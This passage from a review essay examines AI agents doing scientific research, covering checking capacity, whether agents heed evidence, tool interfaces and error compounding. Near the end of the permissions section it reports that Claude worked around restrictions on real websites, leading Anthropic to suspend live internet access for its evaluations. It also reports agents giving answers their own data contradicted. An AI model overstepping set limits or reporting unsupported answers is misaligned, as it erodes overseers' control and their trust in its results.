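Mo assumes that human checking capacity stays constant, which makes the second term zero. If capacity doubled once a year, that term would be 5, and Mo's two doubling times would give factors of about 12 and 1,024. If capacity doubled as fast as output, the ratio wouldn't change. The result is also sensitive to d. With constant capacity, raising d from four months to five cuts the upper figure from 32,768 to 4,096.

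The time horizon is also a poor measure of output. If it rises from 8 hours to 16, an agent can attempt a longer analysis, but that analysis may still end in a single claim. The number of claims depends more on how many runs people start and how many of them succeed. Output could grow faster than the time horizon, because a laboratory can run many copies of an agent at once, or it could grow much more slowly. The measured effect of earlier tools is less than one doubling. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 2.1 million preprints, found that scientists who adopted language models for drafting produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on field and background. However, an agent can do much more than help with drafting.

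Checking capacity is unlikely to stay fixed either. In a small trial reported in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), reviewers with an audit agent found many more planted errors than reviewers who had only the paper and its code. Mo objects that if AI checks AI, someone must check the checker, and the chain can only end in human judgement. This is a real problem for errors the checker misses, but when it points to a faulty line of code, a person may be able to confirm the fault in a minute, even if finding it unaided would have taken a day. Mo gives good reason to expect a wider gap if checking doesn't improve, but the factor of 250 to 30,000 is not a usable forecast.

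### Whether agents follow the evidence

On the reasoning view, the language models themselves limit agent-run science. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs and found that agents often ignored evidence they had gathered. Their argument applies even when the final answer is right. For example, an agent asked to identify the metal in a blue solution might guess copper from the colour, run three tests, ignore the results and report copper. If the metal is copper, a benchmark that scores only answers would count this as a success. But the agent might then report copper for a blue solution that contains cobalt, even though its own tests could have ruled copper out.

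Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how reliable such an agent will be on new problems, and that scoring its answers won't reveal its faulty reasoning. They also say that better scaffolds alone cannot fix this, so developers will have to train models to reason properly about evidence.

This is hard to reconcile with Mo's position that an idea can come from anywhere as long as others can justify it. The conflict matters little where an independent test is quick. A second chemist can soon establish whether the metal is copper, and after that it no longer matters how the agent reached its answer. Where a test takes months, people may have to rely on the agent's reasoning to decide what to test, so bad reasoning does the most harm where checking is slowest.

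*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) challenges the claim that scaffolds can't help. It describes a protocol that takes an agent from hypothesis to test to evidence and ties every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. A planning-style agent used for comparison also moved between hypotheses and tests, but never explicitly updated a belief. Under the protocol, the hypotheses the agent eventually supported and those it refuted began with similar probabilities and ended with very different ones, so the evidence apparently changed its verdicts, though this doesn't show that the verdicts were correct. The results suggest that some of the missing behaviour depends on how the scaffold prompts the model.

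### Leaving the choice of hypothesis to people

On the scientist-led view, agents should do bounded work and people should decide what comes next. In Queen and colleagues' system, agents investigate one hypothesis at a time by searching the literature, writing code and analysing data. After each round, a scientist reads the findings so far and selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. Queen and colleagues argue that scientists must otherwise either supervise every analysis or review a large amount of research they had little part in. They also cite earlier studies in which language models' ideas looked more novel when proposed, but were less feasible, lost novelty once someone carried them out, and tended to resemble one another.

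Choosing which ideas to pursue also means rejecting bad ones. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in those scientists' own papers, and 6,749 took part. If AI does rarely say no, someone else has to reject the bad ideas. *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, an essay that shares the scientist-led view, connects this choice with accountability, arguing that scientists have to "believe in" an idea to select it and have to take responsibility for the results they publish.

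The direct evidence that steering helps is thin. Queen and colleagues ran their system once with a scientist steering it and once autonomously, each time to build a model that predicts how mutations change proteins. The steered run's model reached a median rank correlation with laboratory measurements of 0.551, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous run's model, and did better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. With only one run of each kind, the gap could reflect luck in either run as much as the scientist's guidance.

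*Conjecture Machines* includes a case in which the expert chose worse than the AI. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show who chooses better in general. Still, the scientist-led view holds only if people choose well enough to justify waiting for their decisions, and that may become harder as models improve. Eren and Perez also want AI to support human judgement and not replace it, but they limit their claim to "at this time".

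### More papers and more progress

Everyone cited so far has assumed that science gains when agents produce more results that people can trust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, as quoted in the sceptical essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. In July 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could instead slow scientific progress.

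Narayanan and Kapoor begin with what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. For example, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 had been made in the previous 20 years, compared with only 50% of those that won in 2015. Each measure is open to challenge. Prize committees, for instance, may take longer to recognise good work than they used to. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such flaws and base their argument on several measures that show the same trend.

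One explanation is that scientists can read only a limited number of papers. When more are published, readers fall back on work that is already famous, so a paper that breaks with established ideas is likely to go unnoticed. Authors who know this have a reason to avoid risky work, and universities that judge them by how many papers they publish give them another reason. On this account, using AI to produce papers faster would not speed up progress, because production is not the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect errors to spread, because older machine-learning methods had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields.

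Better checking would deal with the errors, but correct results can also hold back a field. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe could still predict the planets' positions accurately by repeatedly adding small circles to the orbits. AI could likewise keep a wrong theory in use by making its predictions good enough. In mathematics, William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field, although interesting questions remained. His proofs were hard to follow, and he had already proved the theorems that would have earned others credit. An AI that solves a field's open problems without helping people understand them could also lead researchers to leave.

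A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it concerns models like those of July 2025, while AI leaders are predicting what very different future systems will do. This is a fair reply to the worry about errors, which better models may reduce. It is a weaker reply to the point about attention, because readers would still have limited time for a much larger number of correct papers, unless AI also changed how people find and absorb them.

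The best-known measurement of narrowing comes from a team that includes the sociologist James Evans. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations. To measure the range of topics, the team used a language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, in which papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of papers at points p₁ to pₙ, with average position c, the "knowledge extent" is

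KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

or the distance from the centre of the batch to its farthest paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also less likely to cite one another, by 22%, which suggests crowds of researchers around popular results and less exchange among them. The team thinks AI draws people to topics with plenty of data.

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, not science today with science before AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole could have kept its range even if AI users clustered. The data mostly covers older methods, such as image-recognition networks, and the team describes its analysis of generative AI as preliminary. They also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

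*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, however, found that scientists who adopted large language models read and cited more diverse work, including books and newer, less-cited papers. This finding and the earlier one could both hold, because someone can read widely and still work on a crowded topic. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) concludes that the effect depends on the form AI adoption takes, and suggests that AI may let more people contribute ideas by lowering the skill they need.

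The AI's capability may also matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two theoretical models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately powerful AI makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists do more incremental research. Only sufficiently capable AI leads them towards novel work. If that is right, the narrowing of research seen with older tools is weak evidence of what strong agents will do. But more novelty isn't always better in these models, because highly capable AI can spread research so thinly that growth slows.

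### Where the views part

A simple calculation shows why people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the remedy. Suppose agents propose N hypotheses a month, a fraction s of them are correct, and laboratories can test K. If nobody can tell in advance which are promising, the expected number of confirmed hypotheses is

s × min(N, K)

If agents propose 1,000 hypotheses a month (N), laboratories can test 20 of them (K), and a tenth of those tested are confirmed (s), then laboratories confirm two a month. Doubling N doesn't change that number, while doubling either K or s raises it to four. Proponents of the checking view focus on K, and proponents of the reasoning and scientist-led views focus on s. Shared infrastructure most directly raises N, but it can also raise s, for instance if simulations that take little compute rule out hopeless hypotheses before they reach the laboratory.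 The infrastructure view can therefore hold even if laboratories are slow. The argument for restraint is that maximising the number of confirmed hypotheses may be the wrong goal.

Researchers disagree about whether K must lag behind. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that well-designed systems of agents can expand science's capacity to verify as well as to propose, provided that institutions change too. People who hold these views seldom state them as tests, but each view implies something observable.

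| Question | One answer, and what it predicts | The rival answer, and what it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Do better tools and scaffolds make the same model much better at research? | Infrastructure view: yes, on open problems as well as routine workflows | Reasoning view: mainly on routine workflows; agents will keep ignoring contrary evidence elsewhere |
| Will newer models handle evidence well without special training? | Reasoning view: no; the same faults will recur until developers train for the reasoning itself | If the faults belong to older models: yes; ignored evidence will become rarer with each generation |
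| Can checking become cheaper as fast as production does? | Checking view: not in most fields; untested claims will pile up | Jimenez and colleagues: yes, with suitable agents and institutions; expert time per verified claim will fall |
| Do people choose hypotheses better than agents? | Scientist-led view: yes; steered runs will keep beating autonomous ones on the same budget | Case for full autonomy: no; the advantage will vanish as models improve, and waiting for people will cost more |
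| Do more correct results bring more progress? | Amodei's forecast: yes; decades of advances in biology will arrive within years | Case for restraint: not by themselves; papers will multiply while major advances do not |

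## Do stable interfaces make scientific tools usable by agents?

On the infrastructure view, the same language model should do much better research once it can call scientific tools through stable interfaces. Tests support this for calculations that a model can't do unaided. But a stable interface guarantees only that the call works, so an agent can still get a wrong number with no warning.

### Software made for people

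To find out whether a steel plate with a hole in it will bear a load, an engineer might use a finite-element program, which divides the plate into small elements and calculates the stress in each. She draws the plate, clicks the edge that carries the load, picks a material from a menu and checks that the coloured stress map looks plausible. An agent that only reads and writes text can't do any of these steps. It also couldn't see on the screen, as the engineer might, that the previous user had left the material set to aluminium.

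Letting agents type commands instead of clicking solves only part of the problem. Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026), in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, worked with two programs that simulate soil as a mass of particles. One has thousands of commands and the other has several hundred object classes, and both change between versions. Models have seen few examples of these commands in training, so they may invent commands or misuse real ones. A simulation can also run for days. A person watches it and steps in when something looks wrong, while most agents submit the job and wait.

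File formats cause failures unrelated to the science. *CAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering solvers, gives agents ready-made functions for reading and writing data so that it doesn't accidentally test their handling of the file layout. Scripts can also depend on one cluster's queue and folders, so *Bohrium + SciMaster* calls them "bare assets" that are useful to experts who know them but opaque to agents.

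The worst failures are runs that finish normally but give wrong answers. In *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS*, Upadhyay and Reinhart (2026) calculated the peak stress beside a hole in a plate under a pull of 100 megapascals (MPa). Theory gives 300 MPa. The program gave 300 MPa with a mesh of about 6,000 elements but 188 MPa with 164 elements, and both runs finished normally. If the steel yields at 250 MPa, the coarse result would make a plate that will deform permanently look safe. They also cite a benchmark on the commercial package COMSOL, in which 88% of the best agent's calls ran but the agent solved no problem fully correctly.

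### Converting a solver, step by step

Upadhyay and Reinhart's own system avoids some of these failures by limiting the model to turning a request into a structured specification. Templates written by people do the mathematics. The plate tool below is invented, but it follows much of their design.

The first step is to give every input a type, a unit and a range. Young's modulus, the stiffness of the material, must be a number between 0.001 and 1,200 gigapascals (GPa). Poisson's ratio, which describes how much the material narrows when stretched, must lie between 0 and 0.49. An agent can then send this call:

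```json
{
  "name": "solve_plate",
  "arguments": {
    "youngs_modulus_gpa": 210,
    "poisson_ratio": 0.3,
    "plate_width_mm": 1000,
    "hole_radius_mm": 10,
    "applied_stress_mpa": 100
  }
}
```

The solver runs in a container, a package that fixes the versions of the solver, the mesh generator and the libraries they need. The same call therefore runs the same code on a laptop or a cluster. For a long job, the tool immediately returns a job number, which the agent uses later to check the status or cancel the run.

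Upadhyay and Reinhart's system then checks the mesh, the division of the plate into elements, by confirming that the shape has a positive volume and that every named boundary exists. This catches a broken mesh but not one that is too coarse. The system also adds elements around holes by rule of thumb, which in one test cut the stress error from 37% to 23%, still far too much. A safer tool would solve the problem again on a finer mesh and return an error if the peak stress changed by more than, say, 2%.

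Errors must tell the agent what to change. Suppose it has found the stiffness of steel in a handbook as 210,000 MPa and enters that number in the GPa field. The tool returns:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "structuredContent": {
    "code": "out_of_range",
    "field": "youngs_modulus_gpa",
    "received": 210000,
    "allowed": [0.001, 1200],
    "hint": "Value may be in MPa. No job started."
  }
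}
```

Without the range, the solver would have accepted the number. The peak stress would still have been right, because it doesn't depend on stiffness in this problem, but the calculated stretch of the plate would have been a thousand times too small.

When the corrected call finishes, the tool returns the answer with what someone would need to check it:

```json
{
  "isError": false,
  "structuredContent": {
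    "job_id": "plate-0412",
    "peak_stress_mpa": 300,
    "change_on_finer_mesh_percent": 0.4,
    "solver_image": "plate-solver:1.3.0",
    "log": "runs/plate-0412.json"
  }
}
```

Automatic repairs also need to be recorded. If a run exceeds the available memory, Upadhyay and Reinhart's system may try again with a coarser mesh, which could bring back the 188 MPa error unless the agent sees that the mesh has changed. Retries can also change the user's request. In a test of 15 prompts, the model wrote a valid specification at the first attempt for nine and, after error messages and retries, for all 15. But three of those prompts were deliberately invalid, and the retries turned them into acceptable problems instead of rejecting them, so an engineer who asks for something impossible may get a correct answer to a different question.

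The design is also limited to five kinds of physics, and someone must write and review a new template to add a sixth.

### Protocols, registries and skills

If every laboratory designed its own format for calling tools, developers would have to adapt each tool to each agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created, removes most of that work. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that an agent asks a server for its tools and receives each one's name, description and input schema, a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The server can also publish a schema for the output. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, while a bad date or an out-of-range number produces an ordinary result marked as an error, which the model can read and use to correct its call.

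A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deals with some of the hidden state. Servers used to track sessions internally. Now a server that must keep something between calls, such as a loaded mesh, returns an identifier, and the model includes it in later calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project says this makes the state "visible to the model", and it also puts the identifier in the trace. The same release added an optional extension for long jobs and standard names for the labels that link one system's logs to another's.

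The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not specify what the numbers mean. A schema can limit stiffness to a range, but it has no standard field for units, so "GPa" has to go in the input's name or description. MCP also does not require a solver to test its mesh. Its maintainers announced a six-month release schedule in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). That November, they were still drafting a common way to transfer large files. Until it is ready, a laboratory with gigabytes of simulation output needs its own method.

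A tool registry helps agents and developers find servers. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official one as a central store of metadata, so it lists servers but doesn't host them. *The MCP Registry* by StackOne, an integration company, counts just over 23,700 servers in it on 20 August 2026. When the registry launched, Model Context Protocol (2025) asked users to report spam, malicious code and impersonation so that maintainers could remove those entries after they were listed. A listing therefore isn't evidence that a solver gives correct answers. Bohrium's registry is more ambitious, because the platform also runs the tools and is meant to show agents each tool's costs and failure modes.

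Agents can get know-how from skills, which are text files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that they load when a task needs them. Google describes the format as lightweight and open. One Google DeepMind skill fetches predicted protein structures from the AlphaFold database. According to its listing on Tessl, a directory of skills, it tells the agent to ask for a protein's database identifier if the user has given only a name. This is sensible because one name can match proteins from several species. Tessl also notes that nobody has used its site to evaluate the skill's effect.

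The case for storing such knowledge is strongest when a routine job involves many hidden decisions. In *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, the chemistry-software developer cwagen gives the example of simulating a drug molecule bound to a protein. Someone must add missing hydrogen atoms, choose equations for the forces between atoms, and decide how long to let the system settle and how many times to repeat the run. Current models can often work this out, but working it out every time uses tokens, the units of text that models process and users pay for. A tool can build in good choices and reject any others, whereas an agent may ignore a skill that recommends them.

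### What is already on offer

The life sciences have the most tools. According to Anthropic, the research app Claude Science is set up for work on genes, proteins and small molecules, and it can write a computing job and submit it to a laboratory's own cluster. Users can save a working pipeline as a skill for later sessions. The app also uses skills from the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to NVIDIA's biology and chemistry software. NVIDIA (2026) announced the toolkit on 23 June. Google's *Gemini for Science* introduces a similar bundle, Science Skills, for agent platforms such as Antigravity.

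Protein lookups are easy to expose this way because the query is short and changes nothing. Engineering software takes more work. Han and colleagues list an MCP server with 76 tools for COMSOL and another with 19 for PLAXIS 3D, which models soil and tunnels. Their own servers let an agent inspect and change a particle simulation while it runs. In physics, Torres reports that Axiomatic AI opened a public test in September 2026 of Lemma, an assistant that connects to simulation packages.

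All this shows what companies and researchers offer, but doesn't show what scientists use. Anthropic's launch post includes accounts from some users. One of them, Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said some genetic analyses took about a tenth of the usual time. His group validated the results independently, but Anthropic chose which examples to include, so they can't show how often other groups would succeed.

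### The same model with and without tools

The largest measured gains come from giving a model a tool for calculations it can't do unaided. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 four-option questions about water chemistry, first alone and then with the simulator PHREEQC. With the simulator, each model had to write an input file, run the program, find the relevant number in the output and choose an answer. The model received the output either as an outline whose sections it could open or as raw text cut to 100,000 characters.

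| Model | Best score without simulator | With simulator, outline | With simulator, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 40.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

Longer reasoning did not make up for the lack of a simulator. When the models reasoned step by step without it, their scores changed by at most eight points in either direction. The format of the output also mattered. With the outline, Gemini 3 Flash Preview often used up its 24 steps before answering, and it scored lower than it had alone. The strongest models scored slightly higher with the outline and read less text. All six models are now out of date, so the weaker models' trouble with navigation may matter less today.

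Zhang and colleagues stress that models given the simulator also missed some questions they had answered correctly without it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, missed 14 of 84 such questions. These losses are probably less serious than they sound, because having answered a question correctly before made little difference to how models did with the simulator. With the simulator and the outline, Opus got 83.3% of those 84 questions right, compared with 83.5% on the whole test, and the two figures differ by less than eight points for each of the other four models in this analysis. This is what one would expect if many of the earlier answers were lucky guesses.

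PHREEQC already took text files as input, so this test measures access to a simulator more than the quality of an interface. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at DP Technology, the company behind Bohrium, address the question more directly in *Rules to Tools*. Agents had to repair faulty scientific programs under written rules, such as the largest error allowed when a solution is put back into its equation. All the agents could write and run Python, but one group also had a ready-made program that checked the rules. That group completed 29 of 30 repairs, compared with 26 of 30 for the group without it.

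A difference of three repairs could be luck, and on a separate set of 12 tasks each group completed 13 of 24 repairs. On eight of the 15 tasks in the first comparison, another group received the checker's source code to run through ordinary Python instead of a dedicated command. It completed 15 of 16 repairs, the same number as the group with the command. If the checks helped, they did so because someone had already prepared the code, and the dedicated command added nothing to the success rate. The checks most clearly saved effort on a set of equation-solving tasks where nearly every repair succeeded, as agents with the checks produced 31% less text.

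Evidence on written know-how is mixed. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested 87 varied tasks with and without skills written for them, and most results improved with the skills, though a few got worse. The evidence for science is still thin because *SkillBuffBench* (2026) has only four tasks so far, two in materials science and two in biology.

Broad advice did worse than focused skills. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested profiles that tell a model how to work as, say, a bioinformatician or a cardiologist. The profiles come from Kassis's own company, K-Dense, so the disappointing result went against the company's interest. On nearly 4,500 science questions, the model was 0.6 percentage points less accurate with a matching profile than with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", a difference small enough to be chance. Each answer also cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much with the profile.

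On 60 bioinformatics problems that required tools, the model solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without it. The scaffold resent the profile at every turn, which helped exhaust the token budget. Agents with a profile ran out of tokens or time in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 without one. In the one run analysed this way, attempts that finished within budget succeeded about 88% of the time with or without the profile. This is evidence against loading everything an expert might know on every turn, but not against a short skill that an agent opens only when needed.

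The scaffold can also have a much larger effect than the interface. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP with ordinary command-line tools on one software task. With MCP, one model finished the task in four scaffolds, using about 66,000 tokens in one and 2.4 million in another.

### Meaning, versions, choice and permission

A valid input can still be a poor one. In an example from NVIDIA, the model OpenFold3 predicted how two proteins fit together. Its confidence in the fit was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the input included an alignment (a comparison with related proteins' sequences), but only 0.14 without it. An agent that reads the low score can see that the prediction may be unreliable, but some outputs include no such warning. Docking programs, which place a molecule in a protein's pocket, can show whether the molecule is too big to fit, but cwagen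 notes that they predict poorly how tightly it will bind. An agent that ranks drugs by docking score is making a scientific mistake that no input check will catch.

Tools also change after someone has tested them. The July 2026 revision of MCP broke compatibility with earlier versions, although the maintainers now promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Skills can instead become outdated. Anthropic says that skills imported into Claude Science from the code-sharing site GitHub don't update themselves. That keeps a method constant during a study, but a laboratory may go on using a faulty skill after its author has fixed it.

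Adding tools makes it harder for an agent to choose among them. The agent relies on tool descriptions to choose. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, argues that a good description must match the code, cover side effects and errors, and stay short. Choosing well is still hard on complex tasks. The success rate of *SciToolAgent-Evo* (2026), an agent designed to find and acquire scientific tools, fell from 85.7% on the easiest of four task levels to 36.8% on the hardest.

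Han and colleagues gave the model seven tools rather than a separate one for each of thousands of commands, because that many descriptions would have filled its context window, the text it can take in at once. Two tools search and browse the manual, and the other five run code and manage jobs. In one example, the agent found the right command after reading 1.4% of the manual. Seven language models then adjusted a simulated sand sample to match laboratory data, and 20 of 21 sessions succeeded. There was no comparison group without the tools, so the result shows that the design works but not how much it helps. The tool for running code accepts almost anything the engine does, so the agent can use more of the software than it could with a narrow tool. But the tool can prevent fewer mistakes because it lacks the fixed ranges that protect the plate solver.

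The same choice affects permissions, because a tool that runs any code can do more damage than one that solves a plate. The MCP specification recommends that developers always let a person refuse a call, but does not require it. Claude Science asks before using a connector that the user has added, and the user can approve it for one call, a conversation, a project or everything. If an overnight run needs approval for each call, the agent will stop at the first request until someone is there to answer. Broader approval lets it continue, but then nobody checks each call before it happens.

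Confidential data is another difficulty. Several of the app's protein-structure skills can build alignments on a public server, but to do so they must send the server the protein's sequence. A drug company that wants to keep a sequence secret has to supply its own alignment or accept a much less certain prediction without one.

Agents don't always respect the limits people set. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A rule in a skill or a tool description works only if the model follows it, so the server for an instrument or a patient database has to check on every call whether the agent is allowed to do what it requests.

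## Do long runs fail because of tools or because of models?

An agent with working tools and permission to use them can still fail, because a long run gives it many chances to make a mistake. Those who blame infrastructure propose surrounding the model with dependable tools and validation gates. Others, who blame the model's reasoning, think this won't be enough because the model will still mishandle what the tools return.

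### How errors compound

Suppose that a run has n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and that one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The whole run then succeeds with probability

pⁿ

If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, a 100-step run succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Cutting errors from one step in 100 to one in 1,000 would raise the success rate to about 90%.

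A validation gate can have the same effect without a better model. Suppose a gate after each step catches nine errors in ten, never rejects correct work, and makes the agent try again whenever it finds an error. On each attempt the agent is right with probability 0.99, makes an error that the gate misses with probability 0.001, and otherwise has to repeat the step. The chance that the step is right when the agent moves on is therefore

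0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001) ≈ 0.999

and the chance that all 100 steps are right is about 90%. The gate is also cheap to run if each check is cheap, since it will force fewer than one retry per run on average.

This assumes that the gate catches every kind of error equally well. A gate can easily detect that a script has crashed, but it may be unable to detect that the agent compared patients with the wrong control group. If the gate can't detect half of all errors and catches nine in ten of the others, the run succeeds only 57% of the time. Catching all of the others would raise this only to 60%.

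Retries help only if the second attempt is independent of the first. A model that misunderstands a column of data will probably misunderstand it again, and a copy of the same model that reviews the work may make the same mistake. But when one error affects many steps of the same run, the success rate of runs can be higher than pⁿ, the rate expected if each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p. If one run in 100 starts from a misunderstanding that ruins every step, and all the other runs are flawless, then 99% of steps succeed and so do 99% of runs. The formula also counts a run as failed even if the agent later notices its mistake and fixes it.

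The research institute Ai2 (2026) tests agents on literature search, coding, data analysis and end-to-end discovery in its benchmark AstaBench. Agents do reasonably well on the focused tasks and much worse on end-to-end discovery. Errors that compound across steps would produce this gap, but so would harder individual steps in the end-to-end projects.

### 25,000 runs with standard tools

Ríos-García and colleagues designed their study of more than 25,000 runs to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. All agents in a domain had the same tools, with standard descriptions. The researchers ran each of three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, in two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text, while in structured tool calling, the model's interface extracts the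 tool's name and inputs from the output.

Four of the eight domains mainly required the agent to carry out a known method correctly, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine probe. Three others required it to infer something hidden: the metal ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule from its spectra, or the layout of an electrical circuit. To identify metal ions, for example, the agent could add reagents, heat the simulated sample or hold it in a flame, but the sample was small, so unnecessary tests used up material it might need later. The eighth domain, planning a chemical synthesis, fell between these two kinds.

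The best agents were nearly perfect at simulating molecules and building model surfaces when given detailed guidance. Even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion and spectra tasks.

To find out why, the researchers gave the models separate questions on the facts and the reasoning that each domain required. They estimated each model's ability with item response theory, a method also used to score standardised exams. The probability of a correct answer is

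P = σ( a (θ − b) )

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers then used these abilities, along with the domain, scaffold and other settings, to predict success in the actual runs. Of the variance that this analysis explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the environment and the scope of the task for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

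These shares depend on what the researchers chose to vary. The models differed greatly, and GPT-4o was more than a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two scaffolds were simple and differed mainly in the format of tool calls. A study with similar models and very different scaffolds could find the reverse, as EvoMaster's builders did when they compared four scaffolds. The 1.5% is good evidence that the format of a tool call matters little, but almost no evidence about the effects of memory, validation gates or teams of agents.

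The agents in the study already had the standard, well-described tools that proponents of the infrastructure view call for, and they still failed at the puzzles. This counts against the view, because it shows that such tools are not enough. But every agent had the tools, so the study can't show how much worse the agents would have done without them. Their high scores on guided procedures are also what the infrastructure view would predict.

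Ríos-García and colleagues also examined how agents reached their answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of ReAct traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, belief updates and so on. Its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time in a check on 25 traces. In 68% of traces, the agent ignored at least one result it had obtained.

Much of the evidence that agents ignored was probably harmless to ignore, such as routine output they did not need. They ignored evidence most often in the procedural domains (82% of traces), where they performed best, and least often in the puzzles (60%). It is more worrying that in 63% of the puzzle traces, agents stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. Across all domains, agents revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26% of traces, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

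Better context did not help much with the puzzles. In a further experiment, the researchers copied the beginning of an earlier successful run into a new run's history for the agent to continue. In procedural domains, copying one or two good steps was enough to beat the usual success rate. For ions, spectra and synthesis planning, agents improved only when one or two steps remained after the copied part. This weakens the case that a shared store of traces will make every agent better, at least outside routine work. A store could still hold general lessons that are not explicit in a copied run.

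The least encouraging result concerns consistency. Pass^k is the probability that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability q on every attempt at every task, then

Pass^k = qᵏ

For the ion and spectra tasks, Pass^k, the average chance that an agent solves a task in all k attempts, fell below 0.05 once k reached four to six. A success rate of roughly 47% to 61% per attempt would produce this drop. If the agents had solved a tenth of the tasks every time, Pass^k could not have fallen below 0.1, so they were dependable on hardly any tasks.

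An agent with a 50% success rate gets at least one of five attempts right 97% of the time, but all five right only 3% of the time. Making five attempts is very useful if a quick test can pick out the right answer. Without such a test, a scientist may have five conflicting answers and no way to choose between them.

### When the evidence changes and the answer doesn't

All three models in that study are now old, and newer ones might treat evidence better. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this more directly, on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhang and Li edited the data behind 18 benchmark questions about single-cell measurements, which record how active each gene is in individual cells.

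One kind of edit shuffled cells and genes or renamed identifiers but left the evidence intact. Another removed the evidence, for instance by deleting the relevant gene. A third reversed the evidence, for instance by moving a gene's activity to another cell type, so that the data supported a different answer. Zhang and Li chose a statistic for each question in advance and used it to confirm that every edit had the intended effect.

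In one run, an agent was asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The researchers had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed it was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, calling it "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer as correct.

The Claude agents averaged 95% with the original data and still averaged 83% with no data. When the researchers reversed the evidence, these agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The two GPT models were similar, following the reversed evidence in 63% and 65% of runs. The Claude agents scored 41% on Zhang and Li's "evidence-grounded accuracy", which credits a correct answer only if the agent also reacts when the evidence disappears and changes its answer when the evidence is reversed.

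An agent sometimes has good reason to keep its answer. A biologist who saw a well-known marker gene active in the wrong cells might suspect a labelling error before doubting the textbook. But the biologist would say so, and most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of two cell types. It is fairer to blame the multiple-choice format when evidence is missing, because the format forces a choice. Offering the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit that agents in Claude Code earned for unsupported answers.

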